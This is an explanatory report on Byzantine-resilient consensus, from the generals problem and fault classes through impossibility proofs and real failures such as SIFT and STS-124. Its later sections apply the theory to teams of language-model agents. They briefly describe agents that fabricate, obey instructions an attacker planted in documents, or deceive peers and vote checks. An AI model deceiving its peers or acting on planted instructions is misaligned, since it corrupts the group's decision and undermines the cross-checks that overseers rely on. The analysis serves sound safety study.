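# Byzantine-resilient consensus and what it guarantees for teams of AI agents

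## The problem of agreeing when some members cannot be trusted

Byzantine-resilient consensus is a topic in distributed computing, the study of computers that work together by exchanging messages. It deals with groups that must reach a common decision even though some members may stop, malfunction or lie, and nobody knows in advance which ones. Engineers first encountered the problem in the 1970s, in computers meant to fly aircraft, and the theory now underlies replicated databases and many blockchains.

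One faulty agent can stop the others from agreeing in a simple majority vote. For example, four agents, A, B, C and D, must choose between two plans, *go* and *wait*. Each sends its vote to the other three, counts all four votes including its own, and follows the majority; a tie means *wait*. A and B vote *go* and C votes *wait*. D is faulty, and sends *go* to A but *wait* to B and C. A counts three votes to one for *go* and goes, while B and C each count a two-two tie and wait.

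A, B and C all counted correctly and applied the same majority rule, but to different sets of votes, and the rule guarantees matching answers only when agents hold the same votes. Computer scientists call what D did *equivocation*, which means telling different peers different things in the same step. If D had sent the same false vote to everyone, it might have changed the result, but it would have changed it the same way for all three.

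The natural repair is a second round of messages in which the agents compare what they received. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, proved that this works for four agents when one is faulty. Each agent tells the others what it heard in the first round, so A gets three reports of D's vote: *go* from D directly, *wait* relayed by B and *wait* relayed by C. A records the vote that at least two of the reports agree on, or a blank if no two match. B and C do the same. Since A, B and C relay truthfully, all three have the same three reports, and all record *wait* for D. D can lie in the second round too, for instance by telling B that A voted *wait*, but B has *go* from A itself and *go* from C, so B still records *go* for A. The three correct agents now hold identical lists, with two votes for each plan, and all of them wait. Unless the messages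 carry signatures, no such repair can work against one faulty member in a group smaller than four.

### What a solution has to deliver

An *agent* is any participant that receives messages, computes and sends messages. Some papers call it a process, processor or node, or a *replica* when all participants run the same service. A *round* is one step in which every agent sends its messages and then collects what the others sent in that step. The number of agents is *n*, and the largest number of faulty agents an algorithm is designed to tolerate is *f*. The designer chooses *f* beforehand, and the guarantee no longer holds if more than *f* agents are faulty. The algorithm need not reveal which agents are faulty. In the four-agent case, B cannot always tell whether D lied about A or A lied to B.

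Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, call a processor *correct* if it always carries out the instructions of its protocol and never stops taking steps. This definition ignores motives and judgement, so an agent that follows the protocol to a foolish conclusion is still correct, and it becomes faulty if it leaves the protocol to pursue a better plan. A *Byzantine* agent may behave in any way, including lying, colluding with other faulty agents and equivocating. Other faults, such as stopping, are milder.

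In the consensus problem every agent starts with a value of its own, such as a vote or a sensor reading, and must at some point decide on a value that it can never revise. A solution has to meet three conditions, however the faulty agents behave:

- *Agreement*: all correct agents that decide, decide the same value.
- *Validity*: the value is an acceptable one. In the usual version, if all correct agents start with the same value, they must decide that value.
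- *Termination*: every correct agent eventually decides.

Any two of agreement, validity and termination are easy to satisfy without the third. A group that always answers *wait*, whatever values its members start with, satisfies agreement and termination but not validity. If each agent decides its own starting value, validity and termination hold but agreement does not. A group that never decides satisfies agreement and validity but not termination.

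Of the three properties, validity gives the weakest guarantee of quality, and its strength depends on its exact wording. Dwork and colleagues distinguish a strong form, which applies whenever the correct agents all start with the same value, from a weak form, which also requires that no agent be faulty. Even the strong form does not constrain the decision when the correct agents start with different values. In the case of A, B, C and D, two of the three correct agents preferred *go*, yet all three waited because D's vote produced a tie. That outcome still solves the consensus problem.

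Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, wanted to ensure that a few traitors could not make the loyal members adopt a bad plan. They did not formalise this requirement because that would mean defining a bad plan. They argued instead that under majority voting a small number of traitors can change the result only if the loyal members are almost equally split, in which case neither option could be called bad. The argument is reasonable for generals who have all observed the same enemy, but it assumes that loyal members' opinions are a fair guide to which plan is good, and the mathematics does not establish this.

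### One sender and many receivers

The same paper contains the story that gave the field its name. Several divisions of the Byzantine army are camped outside an enemy city, each under its own general, and the generals can communicate only by messenger. They must agree on a plan, but some of them may be traitors. Like "correct" above, "loyal" means only that a general does what the algorithm prescribes.

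Lamport and colleagues then reduced the problem to a single sender. A commander sends an order to n − 1 lieutenants, and the algorithm must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent. This is *Byzantine broadcast*. The hard case is a treacherous commander, who may order one lieutenant to attack and another to retreat. The loyal lieutenants need not work out which order he meant, and there may be no answer, but they must all do the same thing. If he sends no order, they follow a default, which in the story is to retreat.

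If a majority of the n agents are correct, they can reach consensus by running broadcast n times, with each agent in turn acting as commander and announcing its own value. Every correct agent then holds the same list of n values, in which each correct agent's entry is its true value. The correct agents all apply the same rule to the list, such as taking the majority or the median, so they reach the same decision. Pease and colleagues had called this shared list an *interactive consistency vector*, and "interactive consistency" is an older name for much the same problem. Dolev and colleagues (1982) list it alongside "unanimity" and "Byzantine agreement", the last of which became the usual name.

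Broadcast matters even in machines where nobody intends to deceive. Lamport and colleagues give the example of several processors that read one input device over the same wire. A failing device can put a marginal voltage on the wire that some processors read as 0 and others as 1, in which case it has equivocated just as a traitor would. The only remedy the researchers know is for the processors to exchange messages using a broadcast algorithm. If the device sends nonsense, broadcast ensures only that all the processors use the same nonsense, so a system with an important input also needs several independent devices to supply it.

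### Time, and two kinds of promise

The discussion so far has assumed that an agent can tell when a message has failed to arrive, which requires knowing how long to wait. The theory therefore distinguishes three timing models. In a *synchronous* system, message delay has a known upper bound, and there is also a bound on how much faster one agent may run than another, so an agent that has waited past the limit can conclude that the sender is faulty. An *asynchronous* system has no such bounds, so an agent cannot distinguish a slow agent from one that has stopped. Dwork and colleagues report the earlier result that, without a bound on delay, no deterministic consensus protocol (one in which agents make no random choices) can tolerate even one agent stopping.

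Real networks fit neither the synchronous nor the asynchronous model well, because they usually deliver messages promptly but sometimes delay them badly. Dwork and colleagues therefore defined two versions of *partial synchrony*. In one, a bound on message delay always holds, but nobody knows its value. In the other, the value is known, but the bound holds only after some unknown moment, called the global stabilization time. It then has to hold only long enough for the protocol to finish. They point out that a protocol cannot safely guess a bound and treat every late agent as faulty. If the guess is too small, the protocol soon counts every agent as faulty, and because the agreement condition does not cover faulty agents, they may decide on different values without violating it.

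Partial synchrony also makes it natural to split the three conditions into safety and liveness properties. In the informal wording that Manolios and Trefler's *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness* credits to Lamport, a *safety* property asserts that nothing bad ever happens, and a *liveness* property asserts that something good eventually happens. Agreement and validity are safety properties. Once two correct agents have decided differently, for example, they have violated agreement at a specific moment, and nothing later can repair it. Termination is a liveness property, and no one can detect a violation of it at any particular moment, because an undecided agent may still decide later. *Defining liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) showed that, under its formal definitions, every property of a program's execution is a combination of one safety property and one liveness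 property.

Dwork and colleagues show that any protocol that solves consensus whenever the network eventually settles down must preserve safety even if the network never does. Suppose such a protocol could break agreement while the network was unstable. The break would occur at some finite moment, and the network could still settle down afterwards. The protocol would then have failed in a run where the network eventually settles down, which contradicts the assumption. Only termination has to wait until the network is stable. The paper won the 2007 Edsger W. Dijkstra Prize, and the citation from DISC, a conference on distributed computing, singled out this understanding that a system can stay safe at all times and make progress during stable periods.

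### How the problem arose

In 1973 NASA asked SRI, a research institute in Menlo Park, California, to build an experimental computer that could control the safety-critical functions of an aeroplane, according to SRI's *Software implemented fault tolerance*. The computer was named SIFT, from the initials of that phrase. Wensley, Lamport and colleagues (1978) explain in *SIFT* that the crews of airliners at the time could take over from their computers, but NASA was studying aircraft that would save fuel by flying with much smaller margins of stability, and the safety of those flights would depend on the computer. The target was a failure probability below one in a billion per hour over a ten-hour flight. Testing cannot confirm a rate that low, so the team set out to prove the reliability mathematically.

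SIFT ran each critical task on several processors, which typically took a two-out-of-three vote on the results. This required the processors to keep their clocks roughly in step. The standard method for three clocks was for each to read the other two and set itself to the median of the three values. One faulty clock can defeat this method, even though the median is always either a good clock's value or a value between two good ones, and no other method for three clocks avoids the problem. In an example described by Wensley and colleagues, clock A is slightly behind clock B, and the faulty clock C appears slightly behind A when A reads it but slightly ahead of B when B reads it. A and B each find that their own value is the median, so neither makes a correction, and the two good clocks drift apart until the system fails.

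The SIFT team could exclude only behaviour that they could prove to be sufficiently improbable, so they had to allow for a clock that misleads its neighbours in this way, though they conceded that such behaviour may seem "unrealistically malicious". The Byzantine agent therefore entered the theory as a pessimistic assumption about hardware.

Pease and colleagues admit that the designers at first "naively assumed" that a simple majority scheme would work. In a later note on the 1980 paper, Lamport says that people generally believed at the time that three processors could tolerate one fault. He also says that he often gets credit for inventing the problem, but that the SIFT people had formulated it before he joined them. By his account, Shostak found the four-processor solution and the impossibility proof, Pease extended the solution to any number of faults, and Lamport contributed the version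 with signed messages.

Lamport added the story of the generals later, partly for publicity. In a note on the 1982 paper, he recalls that the story of the dining philosophers had drawn a lot of attention to a problem he considered less important, so he decided this one needed a story too. The generals were Albanian until his colleague Jack Goldberg pointed out that Albanians outside Albania might object. Even with the story, news of the result spread slowly. In 1997 a former Boeing employee told Lamport that the company's passenger-aircraft engineers had known of the problem since 1986, but that those working on its military aircraft and the space station still did not understand it in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

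### Teams of AI agents

Developers now put several AI agents, often built on language models, to work on one task. The agents divide the work, pass messages, check one another's results and sometimes vote. Any of them may make things up, follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a document, or perhaps deceive. Some researchers have therefore proposed Byzantine fault tolerance as an approach to AI safety, reasoning that if several models check one another, no single faulty or deceptive model should be able to steer the group. The approach is attractive because the theory doesn't require a list of the ways a member may go wrong, and nobody could write such a list for a language model.

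But the theory tolerates deviations only from the members it counts as faulty. Every other member must follow the prescribed algorithm exactly in every round, including routine steps such as relaying what it heard unchanged. This was a reasonable requirement in SIFT, because a processor without a fault executes its program. A language model receives the protocol as a request in words, and what it does next depends on its training, so its compliance has to be tested by experiment.

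The theory's impossibility results and its positive guarantees apply differently to agents whose behaviour is learned. The 1980 impossibility proof lets an agent decide by any function from the messages it receives to a value. A trained network that turns messages into an answer is such a function, so the limits apply to it as they do to a flight computer. A positive guarantee is a theorem about agents that run a specific algorithm under stated assumptions, which leaves the question of how much of it still holds when the agents' behaviour is learned.

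## Kinds of fault, from stopping to lying

The number *f* in a guarantee means little until the designer states what a faulty agent may do. Computer scientists group the possibilities into *fault classes*, ranging from one in which an agent can only stop to one in which it can do anything. Each class allows everything the milder ones allow.

A *fail-stop* agent halts for good, and its peers reliably learn that it has halted. A *crash* comes without notice and may interrupt a broadcast, so that only some peers get the message. (Dwork and colleagues use "fail-stop" for what this report calls a crash.) An agent with an *omission* fault keeps running but loses some of the messages it sends or receives. A crash is the extreme case, in which the agent loses every message from some moment on. *Timing* faults also include messages that arrive too early or too late, and a lost message counts as one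 that is infinitely late. A *Byzantine* agent can do all of this and also send false content. It can even misquote its peers, unless messages carry signatures, which let others detect any change to what a peer has signed.

| Fault class | What a faulty agent may do | Everyday example | Group size, synchronous | Group size, partially synchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-stop | Halt, with reliable notice to the others | A colleague resigns and everyone gets the letter | f + 1 | f + 1 |
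| Crash | Halt without notice, perhaps mid-broadcast | A colleague's phone dies halfway through a round of calls | f + 1 | 2f + 1 |
| Omission (send or receive) | Lose some outgoing or incoming messages | A spam filter swallows some of the mail | f + 1 | 2f + 1 |
| Timing | Also send messages too early or too late | A postal vote arrives after the count | f + 1 | 2f + 1 |
| Byzantine, with signatures | Anything except forge a peer's signature | A seller signs contracts for the same house with two buyers | 2f + 1 | 3f + 1 |
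| Byzantine, without signatures | Anything, including misquote peers | A gossip who also invents what others said | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 |

In the first four rows, a decision is valid if at least one agent started with that value. The two Byzantine rows use strong validity. Broadcast from a single sender is easier. With signatures and a synchronous network, it works for any number of faults.

Under partial synchrony, the number of agents needed to tolerate f crashes rises from f + 1 to 2f + 1, because agents can no longer tell from silence that another agent has crashed. *Basilic* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2022) explains why this matters. Suppose half the agents may crash, and a network problem splits the group in half. Each half hears nothing from the other and must eventually decide alone, in case the other has crashed. If one half started with *go* and the other with *wait*, they decide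 differently, although every agent was working.

So "seven agents tolerate three faults" is incomplete. Seven agents tolerate six crashes in a synchronous network and three in a partially synchronous one, but only two Byzantine faults in either if there are no signatures. The guarantee also fails if a fault falls outside the chosen class. For example, three agents that act on two matching votes can survive one crash. But if one agent equivocates, it can send a *go* vote to a peer that voted *go* and a *wait* vote to a peer that voted *wait*, and each peer then has two matching votes for a different plan.

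### Byzantine faults without malice

Ordinary components can have Byzantine faults, even when there is no attacker. In *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* (2003), Driscoll, Hall and colleagues complained of persistent misconceptions about these faults, including about whether they occur at all, and gave examples from real systems. Their working definition for designers is any fault that presents different symptoms to different observers, whatever the motive.

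NASA's *Test Stories* describes a Byzantine fault that occurred on 13 May 2008, during fuel loading for the space shuttle mission STS-124. The shuttle had four main computers, which received data over shared cables from remote units. One computer began to disagree with the other three, and three seconds later a second did too, which stopped the countdown. During troubleshooting the remaining two also began to disagree, so no two computers agreed. None of the four was faulty. A cracked diode in one of the remote units had made some of the bits in its signal so weak that whether a computer could read them depended on the sensitivity of its receiver. Four computers are enough to tolerate one Byzantine fault, but the designers had not written the fault-handling algorithms correctly for this kind of fault.

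A small error in timing can divide a group in the same way. In the FIT project, researchers bombarded a controller chip with heavy ions to provoke random errors. The chip was made for TTP/C, a data bus developed for cars and later used in aerospace. Some errors made the chip transmit slightly too early or too late. Chips with slightly fast clocks accepted an early message, while those with slower clocks rejected it. The bus's membership service, which is supposed to keep all the chips in agreement about which of them are working, then cut the two groups off from each other. NASA reports that the fault sometimes persisted until the whole system failed.

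Daniels (2022), in *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?*, attributes an airliner incident to the Byzantine generals problem. All three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 shut down as it landed at Taipei on 14 June 2020, and the aircraft stopped ten metres from the end of the runway. Daniels (2024), in *Byzantine Generals Attack an Airbus A320*, says more tentatively that another incident, in which an A320's thrust reverser stayed deployed on one engine during an aborted landing, "appears to be a variant" of the problem.

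### Counting the classes separately

Treating every fault as Byzantine can waste processors, because five or six tolerate no more Byzantine faults than four do. Lincoln and Rushby (1993), in *A Formally Verified Algorithm for Interactive Consistency Under a Hybrid Fault Model*, note that the extra processors can even lower reliability, because more of them can fail. *Hybrid* fault models address this by counting each class of fault separately. For example, Meyer and Pradhan (1991), in *Consensus with dual failure modes*, combine Byzantine faults with "dormant" faults, which are essentially omission and timing faults.

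Thambidurai and Park had proposed a model with three classes in 1988. Lincoln and Rushby adopted it under plainer names. A *manifest* fault produces a missing value, or one that every receiver can see is bad. A *symmetric* fault delivers the same wrong value to every receiver. An *arbitrary* fault may deliver different values to different receivers, and is the Byzantine case. If there are *b* manifest, *s* symmetric and *a* arbitrary faults, and the agents relay what they heard for *m* further rounds after the first message, the condition is

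n > 2a + 2s + b + m, with m at least a.

When all the faults are arbitrary, m = a and this bound becomes the familiar n > 3a. With one round of relaying, six processors can tolerate one arbitrary fault plus either one symmetric fault or two manifest ones. The classical algorithm, with the same number of rounds, is guaranteed to tolerate only one fault.

The classes depend on what the receivers get, so they do not match the ladder exactly. A processor that crashes before a broadcast has a manifest fault, but one that crashes halfway through has an arbitrary fault, because some receivers get a good value and others get nothing. If a link breaks, the designer can count either the sender as arbitrary-faulty or the receiver as symmetric-faulty, and the second option uses up less of the tolerance.

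Thambidurai and Park's own algorithm mishandled missing values. It replaced a missing value with an error mark, passed the mark on, and ignored all error marks when voting. Suppose there are five processors, the sender sends nothing, and one of the four receivers is Byzantine. The three correct receivers each record an error mark and relay it. The Byzantine receiver then sends each of them a different invented value. Since error marks do not count, each correct receiver adopts the invented value it received, and the three disagree. Adding processors does not help. Lincoln and Rushby's corrected algorithm distinguishes a missing message from a report that a message was missing, and counts those reports as votes. They found the flaw while trying to verify the algorithm with proof-checking software. The original algorithm had a published proof, and Lincoln and Rushby had themselves written a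 proof on paper for a repair that was faulty.

*Basilic* applies the same idea to partially synchronous networks with signatures. A *deceitful* agent sends conflicting messages that could cause a disagreement but otherwise follows the protocol. A *benign* agent never does that, though it may crash or send stale or invalid messages. Anything else is Byzantine. With *t* Byzantine, *d* deceitful and *q* benign agents, consensus is possible exactly when

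n > 3t + d + 2q.

The bound comes from the number of votes, *h*, that an agent must collect before it moves on. Deceitful and Byzantine agents can vote on both sides, so two contradictory decisions can receive at most n + d + t votes in total. Each decision needs h votes, so agreement is safe if 2h is larger than n + d + t. The protocol must also be able to finish without the benign and Byzantine agents, which may be silent, so h can be at most n − q − t. Both conditions can hold only if n > 3t + d + 2q. For example, ten agents can include one Byzantine, two deceitful and two benign agents, because 3 + 2 + 4 is 9. The voting threshold must then be exactly 7. These ten agents tolerate five faults, but they would tolerate only three if every fault had to count as Byzantine.

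A silent agent uses up twice as much of the tolerance as one that contradicts itself, because two conflicting signed messages are proof of fraud, while silence leaves no such evidence. In Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli's protocol, agents compare the signed messages they have received, expel any agent they catch in a contradiction, and lower the threshold to match.

### Where language-model failures fall

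A language-model agent's failures can fall into different classes. A timeout is an omission fault if the answer never comes and a timing fault if it comes late. A refusal is a manifest fault if the protocol has a fixed code for it, because all the peers then see the same non-answer. A refusal in free text is less safe, because one peer may read "I can't recommend going" as an abstention and another as a vote for *wait*.

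Malformed output raises the same difficulty. If every receiver runs the same strict parser, they all reject it, but if the receivers are language models that try to interpret whatever arrives, one may extract an answer where another finds none. As with the shuttle's diode, receivers then read the same bad signal differently. This suggests that a fixed message format, checked by ordinary code, keeps a mild fault from becoming a Byzantine one.

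Confident wrong answers are not crash, omission or timing faults, because an agent with one of those faults never sends false content. In Lincoln and Rushby's terms they are symmetric faults, provided that every peer receives the same answer. In *Basilic* the agent might not count as faulty, since sending everyone the same mistaken proposal breaks no rule of the protocol. He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, therefore call this an *epistemic* fault, in which the agent replies on time, signs correctly and tells everyone the same thing, but endorses something invalid. They concede that counting it as Byzantine is a safe simplification, but object that this hides a practical difference. Enough wrong endorsements of the same proposal can get it approved, while timeouts, abstentions and scattered answers mainly deprive a good proposal of support.

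An agent that follows an attacker's instructions counts as Byzantine. If the surrounding software holds the signing keys and the model cannot reach them, the attacker cannot forge messages from other agents, but can still get the compromised agent to send any message under its own signature.

### Wrong answers counted as crashes

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, treat wrong answers from models as crash faults. Their system breaks a task into small steps and gives each to several language-model agents, five by default, which work separately. A component called the Voting Judge groups the answers by meaning and accepts the largest group if it holds at least 60% of them. If no group does, the system calls in more agents, up to thirteen. Patel and colleagues argue that models do not try to defeat the vote and that their mistakes tend to differ. They conclude that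 2f + 1 agents are enough to tolerate f errors, where Byzantine fault tolerance would require 3f + 1.

But a wrong answer differs from a crash because the agent still votes for it, while a crashed agent casts no vote. This is true even if the agent has no hostile intent, and the cracked diode had none either.

The figure of 2f + 1 can still be right for another reason. All the agents report to a single judge, so no two receivers can hold different versions of an answer, and the agents never have to agree among themselves. If at most f of the 2f + 1 answers are wrong, at least f + 1 are right and outnumber them, even if the wrong answers are identical or an attacker wrote them. SIFT's two-out-of-three vote relied on the same arithmetic.

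This argument depends on the judge working correctly. In the Six Sigma Agent, the judge must recognise that "$5M" and "$5,000,000" are the same answer without merging answers that differ in substance. A language model makes the final choice within the winning group, and no other component checks the result.

It also needs the number of wrong answers to stay within f, which depends on how often errors coincide. The paper's headline result is 3.4 failures per million actions, from thirteen agents that are each wrong 5% of the time. This figure was calculated, not observed. According to the appendix, the failure rates "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", which assumes independent errors. (The formula gives about 1 per million for thirteen agents.) Patel and colleagues also report a correlation of about 0.08 between errors by models from different families. At that correlation,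 their own formula for correlated errors allows a failure rate of about 0.4%, or 4,000 per million.

The extra agents may not help in the cases that matter most. Three matching answers out of five meet the 60% threshold, so if three of the first five agents make the same mistake, the judge accepts it and never calls the other eight. Even if errors were fully independent, at least three of the five would be wrong in about 1,160 cases per million, and the judge would then accept a wrong answer if three of them matched.

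## Why agreement fails once a third of the members are Byzantine

A group that may contain f Byzantine agents needs at least 3f + 1 members to guarantee consensus, unless the agents can sign their messages. A majority of correct agents, such as two out of three, is not enough. The limit holds even on a perfect synchronous network, and Pease and colleagues proved that it holds however many rounds of messages the agents exchange.

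### Three generals and one traitor

Lamport and colleagues explain the smallest case with a commander and two lieutenants, any one of whom may be a traitor.

Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, and he tells Lieutenant 1 that he was ordered to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must attack, because a loyal lieutenant has to obey a loyal commander.

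Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports his order to Lieutenant 1. Lieutenant 1 has again heard "attack" from the commander and "retreat" from his colleague. He cannot tell which of them is lying, so he must attack, as he would under a loyal commander. Lieutenant 2 has heard "retreat" from the commander and "attack" from Lieutenant 1. He would have heard the same messages from a loyal commander and a lying Lieutenant 1, so he must retreat, and the two loyal lieutenants act differently.

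Lamport and colleagues warn readers not to trust this argument. Its conclusion is right, but they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. The weak point is that each lieutenant makes only one report. If the lieutenants kept questioning each other and the commander about what everyone had said, the traitor would have to keep his story consistent throughout, and the argument assumes without proof that he could.

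### Six agents in a ring

Fischer, Lynch and Merritt (1986), in *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems*, closed this gap by showing how the Byzantine agent can produce the messages it needs to send. Their proof starts by assuming, for contradiction, that three programs, one each for agents A, B and C, can reach consensus on 0 or 1 even if one of the agents is Byzantine. The program for A is designed to run with one link to a B and one link to a C, and the other two programs are designed in the same way.

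Now take two copies of each program and connect all six in a ring:

A0 – B0 – C0 – A1 – B1 – C1 – back to A0

The digit is the copy's starting value, so three copies start with 0 and three with 1. Each copy sits between copies of the other two programs, as it would in a group of three, so it cannot detect that it is in a ring of six.

All six agents in the ring start, and none is faulty. The algorithm guarantees nothing about rings of six, but the programs still produce some run, and the proof examines that run two neighbours at a time.

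In the ring, B0 receives messages from A0, and C0 receives messages from A1. An ordinary group of three can reproduce this when B and C are correct, both start with 0, and A is Byzantine. A privately runs the other four programs in the ring, A1, B1, C1 and A0. It sends B whatever A0 would send, sends C whatever A1 would send, and feeds their replies back into its simulation. B and C then receive exactly what B0 and C0 receive in the ring, so they make the same decisions. Validity requires B and C to decide 0 because both are correct and started with 0, so B0 and C0 must also decide 0 in the ring.

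The same comparison works for two other pairs of neighbours:

| Neighbours in the ring | Byzantine agent in the matching group of three | What the algorithm must deliver |
|---|---|---|
| B0 and C0 | A | Both decide 0, by validity |
| A1 and B1 | C | Both decide 1, by validity |
| C0 and A1 | B | Both decide the same value, by agreement |

C0 decides 0 and A1 decides 1, yet the two must decide the same value. This is a contradiction, so the algorithm cannot exist.

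The proof assumes that an agent's behaviour depends only on its program, its starting value and the messages it receives. It also assumes that a Byzantine agent can treat each neighbour as it would in some possible run, even if that run differs from one neighbour to the next. Signatures undermine the second assumption, because A would have to forge the signatures of B and C to pass on messages from B1 and C1. Using a much longer ring, Fischer and colleagues proved the same limit for the weak form of validity, which applies only when no agent is faulty.

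### From three agents to any number

An algorithm that let six agents tolerate two Byzantine members would also let three agents tolerate one. Each of the three would run two of the six programs, giving both its own starting value. If one of the three were Byzantine, it would control only two programs, which the six-agent algorithm can tolerate. The other four programs would agree, and so would the two correct agents running them. But the ring proof shows that three agents cannot tolerate one Byzantine member, so the six-agent algorithm cannot exist. The same argument applies to any group of n agents, up to f of them Byzantine, when n is at least 3 and at most 3f, because the group can be split into three parts of at most f agents each. Lamport and colleagues used this simulation in 1982.

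Slides from Caltech (2019) illustrate the six-member case. Suppose the commander and one of the five lieutenants are traitors. The commander orders two of the loyal lieutenants to attack and the other two to retreat. When the lieutenants compare orders, the traitor among them tells the first pair that its order was to attack and the second pair that its order was to retreat. Each loyal lieutenant now has three reports in favour of its own order and two against, so two attack and two retreat.

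Settling for rough agreement does not reduce the number of members required. Lamport and colleagues considered a commander who orders a time of attack, where loyal lieutenants need only attack within ten minutes of one another, and within ten minutes of the ordered time if the commander is loyal. If three generals could manage this with one traitor among them, they could also agree exactly on whether to attack. The commander would send 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who ended up with 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one with 1:50 or later would retreat. A lieutenant with a time in between would ask his colleague and copy his decision, or retreat if the colleague was also undecided. Two loyal lieutenants' times are at most ten minutes apart, so one cannot decide to attack while the other decides to retreat. Since three generals cannot reach exact agreement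 with one traitor, they cannot reach rough agreement either, so the bound of 3f + 1 applies to rough agreement too.

### Four agents are enough

The bound is exact, because Lamport and colleagues also gave an algorithm that works with 3f + 1 members. The algorithm is called OM(m), where m is the number of traitors to tolerate, so designers set m to f. OM stands for "oral messages", whose contents are entirely under the sender's control. The algorithm assumes that every message arrives, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can detect a missing message.

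OM(1) works much like the two-round exchange among A, B, C and D, but with a single sender. The commander sends his order, the lieutenants tell one another what they received, and each follows the majority of the reports he has, including his own. A missing order or a tie counts as "retreat".

*Consensus problem*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Pisa, includes an example with four generals in which Lieutenant 3 is the traitor and the loyal commander orders everyone to attack. Lieutenant 3 tells Lieutenant 1 "attack" but tells Lieutenant 2 "retreat". Lieutenant 2 still hears "attack" from both the commander and Lieutenant 1, so both loyal lieutenants attack. The group of three had no other loyal lieutenant to outweigh the false report.

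In another example the commander is the traitor, and he orders Lieutenants 1 and 2 to attack and Lieutenant 3 to retreat. The lieutenants are loyal and truthfully tell each other their orders, so each ends up with two "attack" orders and one "retreat", and all three attack. If the commander had instead sent "attack" to one lieutenant, "retreat" to another and nothing to the third, the missing order would have counted as "retreat". Each lieutenant would then have had one "attack" and two "retreats", and all three would have retreated.

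Two traitors require more relaying, because one may be the commander and the other a lieutenant who gives his colleagues different accounts of the order. The algorithm therefore treats each relay as a new broadcast. In OM(2), the commander sends an order to each lieutenant, who then acts as commander in a run of OM(1) to pass it on to the others. In general, OM(m) uses OM(m − 1) for its relays.

With seven generals and two traitors, there are two cases to check:

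- If the commander is a traitor, at most one of the six lieutenants is. OM(1) works for six generals with one traitor, so all loyal lieutenants end up with the same list of reports and make the same decision.
- If the commander is loyal, both traitors may be among the six lieutenants, which is too many for OM(1) to guarantee agreement on what a traitor reports. But OM(1) still delivers a loyal lieutenant's report intact to every other loyal lieutenant. Lamport and colleagues proved that this holds for k traitors as long as there are more than 2k + m generals, and here six is more than five. The four loyal lieutenants' reports are therefore a majority of the six on every loyal lieutenant's list, and all loyal lieutenants obey the commander.

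The relays greatly increase the number of messages the algorithm sends. With seven generals, the commander sends 6 messages, the lieutenants relay them in 30 more, and then they relay what they heard from each other in another 120, so one commander's order takes 156 messages. (The formula in the 1982 paper counts only the last stage.) Consensus on a decision takes seven such broadcasts, or 1,092 messages.

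Later algorithms avoid this growth. In *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, Dolev and Strong noted that the number of messages grew exponentially in all earlier algorithms, and gave algorithms, both with and without signatures, that need only polynomially many. Dolev and colleagues developed an unsigned algorithm that also needs only polynomially many messages but takes 2f + 3 rounds. With two faults, it takes seven rounds, while OM(2) takes three.

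### Enough links and enough rounds

OM(m) assumes that every agent can send messages directly to every other. If some pairs can communicate only through intermediaries, the intermediaries may lie. A network's *connectivity* is the smallest number of agents whose removal would leave some of the others unable to reach each other. (If every agent has a direct link to every other, the connectivity is n − 1.) Dolev (1982) proved in *The Byzantine generals strike again* that consensus is possible exactly when the number of Byzantine agents is less than a third of the membership and less than half the connectivity. To tolerate f Byzantine agents, the connectivity must therefore be at least 2f + 1.

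Connectivity 2f + 1 is enough because it gives any two agents at least 2f + 1 routes that share no intermediary. The sender sends a copy of its message along every route. At most f routes pass through a Byzantine agent, so at least f + 1 copies arrive unchanged, and the receiver accepts the majority version.

Agreement also fails when connectivity is too low, even if there are enough members. Suppose four agents A, B, C and D are connected in a square, so each can talk to only two others. Four members can normally tolerate one fault, but here the connectivity is only 2. The ring proof works with eight agents instead of six, in the order A0, B0, C0, D0, A1, B1, C1, D1. If A is Byzantine, validity requires B0, C0 and D0 to decide 0. If D is Byzantine, validity requires A1, B1 and C1 to decide 1. If B is Byzantine, agreement requires C0, D0 and A1 to decide the same value, which is a contradiction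 because D0 decides 0 and A1 decides 1.

Dolev (1981), in *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment*, showed that the same two conditions apply when the agents do not know the layout of the network. Broken links reduce the number of faulty agents a team can tolerate because, as Lamport and colleagues point out, with oral messages the failure of a link looks the same as the failure of one of the agents it connects. A team whose members communicate only through one coordinating agent has a connectivity of 1, so it cannot tolerate a Byzantine member however large it is, because the coordinator may be the faulty one.

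Consensus also needs a minimum number of rounds. Fischer and Lynch (1982) proved in *A lower bound for the time to assure interactive consistency* that an algorithm that tolerates f Byzantine agents needs f + 1 rounds, so OM(m) uses as few rounds as possible. Dolev and Strong showed that this holds whatever information the agents exchange, including signatures. Lamport and Fischer extended the result to milder faults in *Byzantine Generals and Transaction Commit Protocols*. The blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019) gives the version for crashes. Any protocol that tolerates f crashes among at least f + 2 agents has some run that lasts f + 1 rounds.

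For one crash, the reason one round is too few is fairly simple. Suppose that a one-round algorithm works for a group of at least three agents. If every agent starts with 0, they all decide 0. Now change this run one step at a time:

1. Let the first agent crash just before sending its last message, so that one peer doesn't receive it. The remaining agents notice no difference and still decide 0, so by agreement the peer must also decide 0.
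2. Remove the first agent's other messages one by one. The decision remains 0 each time, for the same reason.
3. Once the first agent sends nothing, change its starting value to 1. No other agent can notice.
4. Restore its messages one by one. Again only one peer notices a difference at each step, so the decision is still 0.

The first agent is now working normally and starts with 1, but the group still decides 0. Repeating the four steps for every other agent produces a run in which all agents start with 1 and decide 0, which violates validity.

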